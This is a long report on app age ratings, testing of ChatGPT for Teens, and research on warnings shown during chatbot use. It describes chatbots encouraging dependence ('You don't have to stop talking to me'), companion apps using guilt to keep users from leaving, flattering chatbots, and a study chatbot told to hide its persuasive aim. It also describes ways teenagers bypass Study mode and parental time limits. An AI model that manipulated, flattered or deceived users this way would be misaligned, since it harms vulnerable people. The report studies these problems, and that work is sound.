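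Carter's team also compared the ages that Apple's store, Google's store, the privacy policy and the terms of service gave for each of Australia's 31 top-grossing mobile games. Only one game had the same age in all four, and 58% had four different ages. Some of these conflicts may not be errors, since a privacy policy's minimum age usually reflects data-protection law rather than violence or gambling, but parents have no easy way of knowing that.

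### AI companions rated for children

Reports that app stores listed romantic AI companions as suitable for children are correct for many small apps, but not for the best-known ones on Apple's store. Many small apps were rated 4+ in the Deepsee.io count described earlier, while PPC Land reports that Character.AI, PolyBuzz, Chai and Replika were all rated 17+. Apps rated 17+ made up 49% of the listings and received 81% of all user reviews, which suggests that most use was in apps already marked for older users.

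The count does not show what the companions in the 4+ apps say. An app called "My Virtual Girlfriend" probably deserves a higher rating, but its name is weaker evidence than its conversations would be. PPC Land also describes a product whose developer declared it suitable for 13-year-olds in one store and only for adults in the other. Unless the two versions differ, at least one of those ratings is wrong.

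An earlier review by the campaign groups Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action reached similar conclusions. The groups examined about 800 apps on Apple's store in 24 hours and judged the age ratings of roughly 200 too low, according to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent*. Tech Edition's *Inappropriate apps found rated safe for young children on Apple's App Store* lists AI girlfriend apps among them. The groups were looking for bad examples, so their figures don't show that a quarter of all apps are rated wrongly.

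The two stores can also disagree about a well-known app. Apple removed the companion app Talkie worldwide in November 2026 after a child-safety investigation, but Google Play in the United States still rated it Teen (Kowalski, 2026, *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*).

The best test of whether a wrong rating gets past parental controls involved "nudify" apps, which use AI to alter photographs so that people appear undressed. Apple and Google both ban these apps from their stores. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for a 13-year-old boy and found 135 such apps available. Two of the accounts, one Apple and one Google, had parental controls that were supposed to allow only apps suitable for 13-year-olds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), 24 of the apps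 still downloaded on the Apple account and 51 on the Google account. Apple's controls let the 24 through because they were rated as suitable for that age.

Some of the 135 apps only add bikinis or lingerie and don't produce nudity, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). A parent who had switched on the controls would still not have expected any of them.

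Bot Mutiny reports that Apple and Google review apps before listing them but largely rely on developers to decide which ages an app suits. In Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, Google's spokesperson says that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play. However, the coalition also starts from the developer's answers. Apple's new 18+ rating for romantic companions will have the same weakness unless Apple checks what developers declare.

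### Standards that move

Film ratings come from people who have no stake in the film and watch all of it, but their standards can change over time. *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), by Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, compared American films released from 1992 to 2003 with their ratings and concluded that the raters had become more lenient. *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), by Bushman and three colleagues, found that gun violence in top-grossing PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985. By about 2009, these films were as violent as R-rated ones.

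Films with the same rating can contain more gunfire than they used to even if the raters' standards haven't changed. Raters also consider how bloody and realistic a scene is, and filmmakers can cut the blood and keep the shooting. A board that tries to reflect parents' opinions will also change its standards on purpose as those opinions change. Either way, a father who remembers the PG-13 films of his own childhood may misjudge a new one.

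When a rating standard becomes stricter, older products can also keep ratings they would no longer receive. PEGI's new criteria apply to games submitted from June 2026, and existing games keep their ratings unless an update warrants a new one. A 2025 football game that sells random packs of players can therefore keep a low rating while its 2026 sequel is rated 16. Parents comparing the two would reasonably think the new game was less suitable for children, although only the rule had changed.

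### Products that change after the rating

A film is finished when the ratings board sees it, and every viewer gets the same scenes. An online game is less fixed, because its publisher can add a loot box in an update and other players can say anything in its chat. Between updates, though, its rules and shop are much the same for everyone.

A chatbot's output depends on at least four things:

- The user. The account's age, its settings and the chatbot's memory of past conversations can all affect a reply.
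- The prompt. A chatbot may refuse a blunt request and answer the same request when a teenager calls it a school project.
- The length of the conversation. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four often gave suitable answers to a single clear message, but became much less reliable as conversations grew longer.
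- The current version of the model. AI models can gain new abilities weekly or monthly, KRDO reports, whereas many physical products barely change after they go on sale.

Even when all four stay fixed, a chatbot can answer the same prompt in different ways, so a tester who sees one safe reply can't tell how often the product replies safely.

### Ratings for features

Game rating boards have partly solved this problem by rating features as well as content. A board can check whether players are able to block a stranger in a game's chat, even though it can't predict what the stranger will say.

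Germany's games board, the USK, has done this since January 2023. According to the board's figures for 2024, reported in a law firm's client briefing (Reed Smith, 2026), at least one of the new criteria applied to about 30% of the games submitted, and roughly a third of those got a higher rating because of it. Features therefore raised the rating of about one game in ten. Under the old approach, those games would have had lower ratings even if the raters had described every scene correctly.

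PEGI worked with the USK on its own version. In addition to the thresholds for loot boxes, daily rewards and unrestricted chat described earlier, PEGI now rates games with time-limited purchase offers at least 12. It rates games that use blockchain items, a kind of tradable digital token, 18.

The same approach would suit chatbots, although PEGI's criteria cover only games. A rater could check whether an app offers romantic characters, remembers personal disclosures, sends messages to bring users back or lets a child switch off its protections. These design choices vary less than individual replies. But an app can have a feature that doesn't work, as the Youth AI Safety Institute found when it tested ChatGPT for Teens.

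### Testing ChatGPT before and after the teen version

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, before OpenAI launched the teen version on 18 August. The testers ran the same prompts again on similar accounts from 25 August to 28 September. They used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each round.

The most careful part of the testing concerned mental health. Three psychiatrists first reviewed 390 prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

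| ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

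The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the 74%. But ChatGPT had missed almost as many before the launch. The three-point fall amounts to about six replies, which could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in the share of replies naming a hotline is harder to attribute to chance. That share fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

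ChatGPT maintained other protections. It refused romantic and sexual role-play in both periods, and it generally did not give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound, and in some areas better than before. Its later replies were about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade level.

ChatGPT acted like a friend in tests, despite the promise that it would not. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had given the same answer before the launch. In other conversations it named a favourite colour and described its interests. It also refused a violent role-play, then began it in the next sentence.

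The homework features were easy to avoid. In 80 runs with Study mode off, ChatGPT suggested it 91% of the time but completed the assignment every time. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. If a parent had scheduled Study mode, a teenager could leave it by deleting "@study" from a message. Changing the device's time zone got around a parent's limits on hours of use.

The institute cannot be certain that the teen version caused any of these changes. OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between July and September, and the testers had no comparison group of teenage accounts without the new features. They also didn't calculate how often different scorers agreed. These problems affect the comparison between the two periods more than the finding that ChatGPT often failed to offer help in September.

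### The dispute over parental alerts

Testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account to find out what triggers OpenAI's safety alerts to parents. They posed as teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed or had an eating disorder, and talked to ChatGPT for between a few minutes and an hour, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

The institute did receive four alerts for accounts that it had used for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came within an hour, on an account that had sent 251 prompts calling for a crisis resource. None of the alerts gave the time of the conversation. The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

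OpenAI has a different explanation. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said much of the testing may therefore have ended too early.

Both explanations fit most of the results, because the older accounts had longer histories and had also been linked for longer. New accounts linked for more than three hours could show which is right. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, says in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that there were several such accounts and that none produced an alert. If so, the delay cannot explain every missing alert, but several accounts are too few to support a firm claim about how the system works.

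A better test would link all the accounts a day in advance. Some would have no history, others months of homework questions, and others weeks of distressing conversations. If only the last group produced alerts, the institute would be right.

OpenAI's explanation also shows that it had given parents incomplete information. The company mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after reviewing the institute's findings. Before then, a mother who linked the accounts one evening because she was worried about her daughter could have assumed that alerts were working that night.

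### OpenAI's other objections

OpenAI's reply on age prediction is stronger. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, said they were 13 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was too short to contradict the two-week claim, but it shows that a 13-year-old with a false birth date can spend at least a week without the full protections.

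OpenAI says its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. Both this and the institute's finding on crisis referrals could be true. The institute measured how often replies to a fixed set of prompts included a crisis resource, while OpenAI's number could rise because teenagers asked about different things or because ChatGPT gave hotlines to people who didn't need them. The institute saw some unneeded referrals in its own test, where ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that did not call for one. An outsider would need OpenAI's data to know which explanation is right.

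OpenAI and the institute agree that teenagers can turn off Study mode, but they disagree about what the feature is for. OpenAI says it chose to let teenagers leave after consulting education experts and teenagers. The institute counts this as a failure because a parent who schedules study time would expect it to last. A label that said "your teenager can turn this off" would satisfy both.

These objections weaken the findings on alerts and age prediction but barely affect those on referrals and friendly language. They also would not change the overall rating. The institute's rules require a chatbot to respond properly to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and ChatGPT missed that threshold for suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. Any one of those failures makes the safety score "unacceptable".

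### Comparing the ratings

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains how the organisation combines the likelihood of a harm with its consequences. If the consequences are severe, the rating is "high" when the harm is unlikely and "unacceptable" when it is any more likely. This is reasonable for a danger that could kill a child, but it also means that very different products can get the same label.

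| Product | Date | Overall rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, under-13 and teen versions | September 2025 | High | Some unsafe material; missed serious mental health symptoms |
| Grok | January 2026 | Unacceptable | Kids Mode failed; erotic companions open to teenagers |
| ChatGPT, including the teen version | October 2026 | Unacceptable | Missed crisis referrals; unreliable alerts; acted like a friend |

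According to Common Sense Media (2026), Grok offered teenagers companions designed for erotic role-play and produced sexually violent language even in Kids Mode. ChatGPT refused such role-play. Many parents would consider this the most important difference between the two products, but the overall ratings don't show it.

The table also doesn't show that Gemini is safer than ChatGPT, because Gemini's "high" rating and ChatGPT's "unacceptable" rating come from different tests. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) reports on tests done a year earlier, and the institute has since added tougher tests for severe harms. Two months after its "high" rating, Gemini was among the four chatbots that Common Sense Media judged unacceptable for mental health support.

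ChatGPT's ratings have the same problem. Common Sense Media once called it a "moderate risk", according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. It then rated it "high" in October 2025 and "unacceptable" a year later. The institute warns that its last two assessments do not measure how ChatGPT changed, because the tests changed too.

Criticism of chatbots' follow-up questions shows how hard a changing standard can be to meet. In 2025, Common Sense Media criticised chatbots for ending replies with questions that kept teenagers talking. By September 2026, ChatGPT had almost stopped asking questions in crisis conversations, and the institute criticised it for no longer checking whether the teenager was safe. The two criticisms are compatible, since "Are you safe right now?" has a different purpose from "Want to talk more?" But a company that removed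 all questions to fix the first problem would also have stopped checking on teenagers' safety.

### When a rating reassures too much

A rating that is too mild could lead parents to stop checking, and the name "ChatGPT for Teens" might do the same. Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at the institute, said parents would expect the new version to warn them of trouble, avoid acting as a friend, and teach rather than do homework (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). In his view, it behaved much as before on all three, and parents would have no way to see that.

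When testers using adult accounts told ChatGPT they were 13, it acknowledged their age and sometimes adjusted its answers, but it did not turn on the teen protections. A parent who saw such a reply could easily assume the protections were on.

None of these assessments measured whether parents supervise less closely after seeing a mild rating or a reassuring name. The danger is plausible, but its size is unknown. Researchers could test this by randomly showing parents either the product's description alone or the description with its test results, then asking how closely they plan to supervise.

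Ratings that are too harsh also cause problems. If nearly every chatbot is rated "unacceptable", parents can't use the rating to choose a safer one, and some will stop believing it. But when testers made similar disclosures to mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes, which suggests that the institute's standards can be met.

### What a valid AI rating would need

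A rater first needs enough conversations to detect rare failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that a tester sees no failures in *n* independent conversations is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that a chatbot's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3 ÷ *p* conversations without a single failure. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 conversations, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. For a product with more than a billion weekly users, a failure rate of one in 1,000 could still affect many teenagers.

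Test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Torney acknowledges in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product". Companies have records of how teenagers talk to chatbots and could share samples with testers under strong privacy protection. Testers would then know how common each kind of conversation is, as well as how the chatbot handles it.

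Long conversations need their own tests, even if a chatbot's replies don't get worse as the conversation goes on. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in a 100-reply conversation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Common Sense Media found that safeguards weaken over time, which suggests the real risk could be higher than a short test would indicate.

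After each major update, the rater should repeat at least part of the test. A full assessment can take weeks, according to Torney, so a practical system would run a set of prompts automatically after every update and bring in human testers if the results changed. Some prompts would have to stay secret, or a company could train its chatbot to pass the test without making it safer in other conversations.

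Every rating should also expire. The sensible limit would be the next major update or a fixed period, such as six months, whichever came first. ChatGPT's "high" rating from October 2025 was almost a year old when the institute replaced it, and the product had changed substantially by then. An expired rating could remain visible, marked as out of date, so that parents would not take a missing rating as a good sign.

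Raters should state which version and uses a rating covers. A result for a linked teenage account does not apply to a child who uses ChatGPT in a browser without signing in. In its 2025 advice on Gemini, Common Sense Media accepted independent use by teenagers for schoolwork and creative projects but not for emotional support, which was more useful in this respect than its overall rating.

For ChatGPT, such a label might read: "Tested August to September 2026 on accounts for 13-year-olds. Refused sexual role-play. Offered a crisis or medical resource in 74% of the cases that needed one. Expires at the next major update." A parent could read it in about ten seconds.

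## Do warnings shown during use change behaviour?

Warnings on sugary drinks lead some teenagers to choose something else, but a screen-time reminder on TikTok reportedly cut teenagers' use by less than 2%. Researchers have tested notices inside AI conversations only on adults, in short chats. A notice that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference, but telling participants that it had instructions to change their minds halved its effect on their opinions.

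### Sugary drinks

The best evidence that warnings can change what teenagers do comes from research on sugary drinks. In an online survey, VanEpps and Roberto (2016) asked more than 2,000 Americans aged 12 to 18 to choose a drink from a vending machine. Some saw no labels, some saw calorie counts, and the rest saw one of four health warnings. Of those who saw no labels, 77% chose a sugary drink, compared with 61% to 65% of those who saw a warning.

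Nobody in that experiment bought or drank anything. In *Sugary drink warnings*, a 2020 meta-analysis, Anna Grummon and a colleague pooled four experiments in which 1,407 people made real choices. Warnings reduced purchases of sugary drinks by a *d* of 0.17. The gap in the imaginary vending machine experiment is equivalent to a *d* of 0.3 to 0.4, about twice as large. People probably find it easier to give up an imaginary soda than a real one, which may explain part of the difference, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

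Few studies have recorded what adolescents buy. *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters* (Chacón, Barnoya and colleagues, 2026) did so at three private schools in Guatemala City, where research assistants at the tills logged more than 16,000 purchases by students aged 12 to 18. After four weeks without posters, two schools put up a poster that marked six drinks "high in sugar", with advice to avoid them and drink six others instead. The third school put up a poster with the same drinks and calorie counts but no advice.

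Compared with the control school, the odds of buying a sugary drink fell by 36% in the schools with the warning, and the odds of buying one of the other drinks rose by 53%. Students bought about 5.5 grams less sugar per drinks purchase. Those who still bought a sugary drink didn't buy a smaller one.

The posters seem to have worked without changing how healthy students thought the drinks were. Students in the schools with warnings didn't rate soda or fruit drinks as any less healthy, and only 20% of those surveyed there recalled the warning labels. The poster may have served mainly as a prompt at the counter, with an easy alternative printed beside it.

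The result is uncertain because the study included only three schools. If something else changed at the control school that month, it would look like an effect of the warning. The assistants at the tills may also have made students self-conscious about buying soda under a poster warning against it.

It is harder to change behaviour with a chatbot notice than with a drink warning. A student at a school counter makes one decision, before drinking anything, and can order water as easily as soda. A teenager who sees a notice mid-conversation has already started using the chatbot, and may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. The notice also has to compete with the conversation itself. Chacón and colleagues also describe an experiment with 404 German adolescents in which drink warnings worked less well beside an attractive picture of the drink, especially for the younger participants.

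### How discouraging a warning seems

Grummon later led a study of the kind of social media warning that Murthy proposed. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people’s social media use* reports that 1,012 people aged 13 to 29, about half of them under 18, rated 14 messages about social media and a control message about seatbelts. One of the 14 suggested taking a break and resembled a TikTok prompt. Each message appeared on a mock Instagram page.

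Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and how much it made them aware of the harms. They rated every warning above the seatbelt message. Warnings about depression, anxiety and mental health in general scored highest. All the health warnings except those about addiction scored higher than the suggestion to take a break.

The study measured how discouraging participants found the messages, not how much they used social media. A 15-year-old can sincerely find a warning discouraging and still open the app an hour later. The comparison message, about seatbelts, gave no reason to close Instagram, so almost any warning about social media would seem more discouraging. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

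Studies of vaping messages often don't measure behaviour either. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* describes a trial with 928 adolescents that measured their reactions, knowledge and beliefs, but not whether they vaped.

The Stanford ratings are more useful for choosing which warnings to test next. Based on them, a message naming a harm young people recognise seems a better candidate than a general suggestion to pause. Grummon says researchers still need to find out how pop-ups change behaviour, since most of what they know comes from warnings that stay on a packet or bottle.

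### Reminders to take a break

The clearest figure for how reminders affect teenagers' use comes from a lawsuit. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they can easily bypass or switch off. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes a complaint by the state of Kentucky that quotes an internal experiment, in which the time-limit prompts reduced teenagers' average time on the app from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or by 1.4%.

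If teenagers' daily times had a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the 1.5-minute drop would be a *d* of −0.025, an eighth of the conventional threshold for a small effect (0.2). The average teenager was already well past the 60-minute limit, so the result can't be explained by too few teenagers reaching it.

The figure comes from Kentucky's account of a TikTok document. TikTok said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the prompt's design if it cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. If that is true, the experiment tested a prompt that TikTok wanted to be weak, and a more insistent one might do better.

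Teenagers had to switch on Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, launched in 2021, and hardly any did. An internal document put the share who used it at 1.8% at one point, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). In the same trial, former Meta data scientist George Volichenko said that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users switched the feature on and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

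Mosseri wrote in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the break reminder kept it on. He later told the court, "Most teens didn't want it," as quoted by The Jerusalem Post (2026). Both statements can be true, because the few teenagers who look for a break reminder are the ones most likely to want it. Neither shows how a reminder affects a teenager who sees one without asking for it.

According to Volichenko's testimony, Instagram considered switching the reminder on for everyone but decided against it because it expected its main measures of use to fall. People inside the company feared large declines, so they apparently thought that an automatic reminder would work. Their fear is much weaker evidence than a measured decline, and the decline TikTok measured was tiny.

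Meta made the reminder automatic for teenagers in late 2024. Platformer reports that under a 2026 settlement with state attorneys general, it also appears after every 15 minutes of use. The same settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and Meta says they will need a parent's permission to turn the limit off. If their use falls, the limit will probably be the main cause, but nobody will know unless Meta tests the two measures separately.

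Reminders on chatbots may reach fewer people. OpenAI reported in October that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so a reminder that appears only after a long session would miss most of them. It would still reach its intended users, the small group who talk for hours.

Companion apps can also undo the effect of a reminder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an AI model play the user on six popular apps, chat briefly and say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with an emotional appeal to stay, such as guilt or a hint that it had something to reveal. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

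If a break reminder persuades a 16-year-old to say goodnight and the AI companion replies, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," the teenager may stay. A test that records only total minutes would count the reminder as a failure, even though the app's reply kept the teenager there.

### Warning people about flattery

Two experiments from 2026 tested notices inside AI conversations. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, or flattery by a chatbot. They asked 2,610 adults to discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

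Each person sent eight messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no banner or one of three, which stayed above the chat throughout:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A warning that the chatbot is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The same warning, with a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right in the conflict. They also said how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change. The table gives each banner's effect size (*d*) compared with no banner.

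| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

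All the effects in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and say they were less likely to use it again. The warnings did not reliably make people less convinced they had been right, or more willing to apologise.

The gap between trust and influence is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the longest warning's effect on participants' belief that they were in the right runs from −0.20 to +0.02, so a benefit as large as the drop in trust is still possible. Before the experiment, the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and their results don't rule out a benefit of that size from either flattery warning. They can be more confident that the longest warning did little to make people more willing to repair the conflict.

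Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much of its influence remained despite the warnings. Earlier experiments had found that such chatbots make people less willing to reconcile than more balanced ones do. The experiment also measured only people's intentions and didn't check whether they apologised.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why the warnings might fail. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. People may accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. A warning may also make people wrongly believe they understand the system, and so rely on it more. The experiment didn't test these explanations, but the first fits its results best.

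General disclaimers may also have little effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study of disclaimers on advice, concludes that people generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. It reports average trust of 3.94 on a five-point scale.

### Revealing what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a more specific notice and found a much larger effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax. The chatbot had instructions to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

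One group saw no notice. Another had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person, and then saw a banner with the same information during the chat. The last group's card also included a statement that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

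| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, with the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the labelled and unlabelled groups was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Revealing the aim and instructions roughly halved persuasion (*d* of about 0.25), and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

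Nearly 98% of the people who saw the AI label remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it. In every group, including people who saw no label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

Participants did not at first know that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds. Once they learned this from a notice, they argued with it more in their heads and rated it as more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. The notice seems to have made them more critical without provoking much reactance, the urge to resist when people feel their freedom is threatened.

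People who saw the notice sent slightly more messages than people who did not (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0), though everyone had to complete at least two rounds. A notice can therefore make a chatbot less persuasive without reducing its use. Lawmakers who want teenagers to spend less time with AI companions would need evidence of how notices affect time spent, even if a notice made the companions less influential.

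In two large experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warnings on social media posts with misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts and less willing to share them. Labels that only disclosed the use of AI did not necessarily change what people would do with a post.

### Why one notice worked better than the other

It is unclear why the flattery warnings had so much less effect than the disclosure about persuasion, since both described the chatbot's behaviour. Wording may explain part of the difference. "May agree with you" describes a general tendency, so users can assume that their own conversation is an exception, whereas "is instructed to change your opinion" describes the conversation they are about to have.

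The subject also differed. Someone who learns that a chatbot is promoting a flat tax loses little by becoming sceptical, but someone who has just heard that they treated a friend fairly has a reason to keep believing it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the study of personal conflicts with a banner that reads, "This chatbot has been told to take your side in this argument." If people then became less sure that they were right, the original warning was too vague. If they didn't, flattery is probably harder to resist than political argument.

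An honest notice of this kind is harder to write for commercial chatbots because there may be no secret instruction to reveal. A chatbot can learn to flatter users without being told to, when developers train it on the replies users prefer. "We trained this chatbot on answers people liked, so it tends to take your side" would be accurate, but nobody has tested whether it works as well.

A notice about purpose also depends on the company telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such notices to be binding and open to audit. Their experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered, because the notice presented the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal it together.

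### Could reminders do harm?

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot is not human could distress them or deepen their dependence on it. Their argument combines well-supported claims about chatbot users with untested claims about reminders.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| People become attached to chatbots they know are not human | Several studies of users |
| Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human | Users' own accounts |
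| Confiding strengthens attachment | Decades of research on intimate disclosure |
| A reminder makes people confide more | Conjecture |
| Some users are sad that their companion isn't human | Users' own accounts |
| A reminder causes or deepens that sadness | Conjecture |
| A reminder could lead a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot | Conjecture, prompted by one final message |

Some users do describe the feelings the argument relies on. One person in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) valued "something that listens without judgment, even if it's not real". A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was "really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt like having no one else.

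The second person was already sad without a reminder. A notice might make such moments more frequent, or it might add nothing for someone who thinks about the problem constantly. Interviews can't show which is true.

There is some indirect evidence that telling users a chatbot is not human could lead them to confide in it more. According to *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, human-like features sometimes make people disclose less to counselling chatbots, so people could disclose more to a chatbot that seems less human. But a notice doesn't change the chatbot's voice or manner, and most users already know it isn't human, so the finding may not apply to notices.

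There is much less evidence about suicide. In the interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo mentions the final message described earlier and two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both teenagers had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to other realities. Campos-Castillo says it is unclear whether this interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress caused both the interest and the chatbot use. Neither case shows that a reminder contributed to a death.

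The experiments with adults are slightly reassuring, because they should have detected it if short reminders strongly increased or reduced closeness for most people. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" did not detectably change how understood or cared for people felt. In the British experiment, the AI label changed people's warmth towards the chatbot by less than 5.2 points out of 100 in either direction.

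But these participants had only just met the chatbot, whereas the argument is about lonely people who have talked to the same companion for months. A small average effect could hide serious distress in a few such people. Laestadius, quoted by UW-Milwaukee, said it would be "a mistake to assume" that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. The evidence supports this caution about the benefits of reminders better than it supports the prediction that they will cause harm.

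### The case for reminders

The closest evidence on minors supports telling them that a chatbot has no feelings. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project. One chatbot replied in a warm, personal style ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). The other mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone.

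| Children's rating, from 1 to 5 | Warm, personal chatbot | Neutral chatbot that denied having feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in closeness is about 0.6 standard deviations, far larger than any banner's effect on trust. The difference in helpfulness could be due to chance, so the neutral chatbot may have seemed less like a friend without seeming much less useful.

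Changes to the chatbot's tone could explain most of this. The neutral chatbot denied having feelings, but it also avoided the word "I", cited research and offered no promises of support. A warm chatbot might have scored just as high on closeness with a notice above it as without one. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for changing how chatbots talk than for adding reminders. Participants also read somebody else's conversation, which is a weak substitute for confiding in a chatbot themselves.

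The study also shows why a teenager might resist a more reserved chatbot. Among children who gave a preference, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the neutral one. Those who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one. If one app made its companion more reserved, the children who preferred the warm chatbot would have the strongest reason to look for another app.

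Reminders may also be more informative for children than for adults. The British adults knew that they were talking to AI, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which younger adolescents were more likely to attribute human qualities to chatbots. An 11-year-old may know that a companion is a computer program and still think that it misses them. That child would learn something from "This AI can't miss you" but not from "This is AI." Neither adult experiment tested a notice that the chatbot has no feelings, so they provide little evidence of how well one would work.

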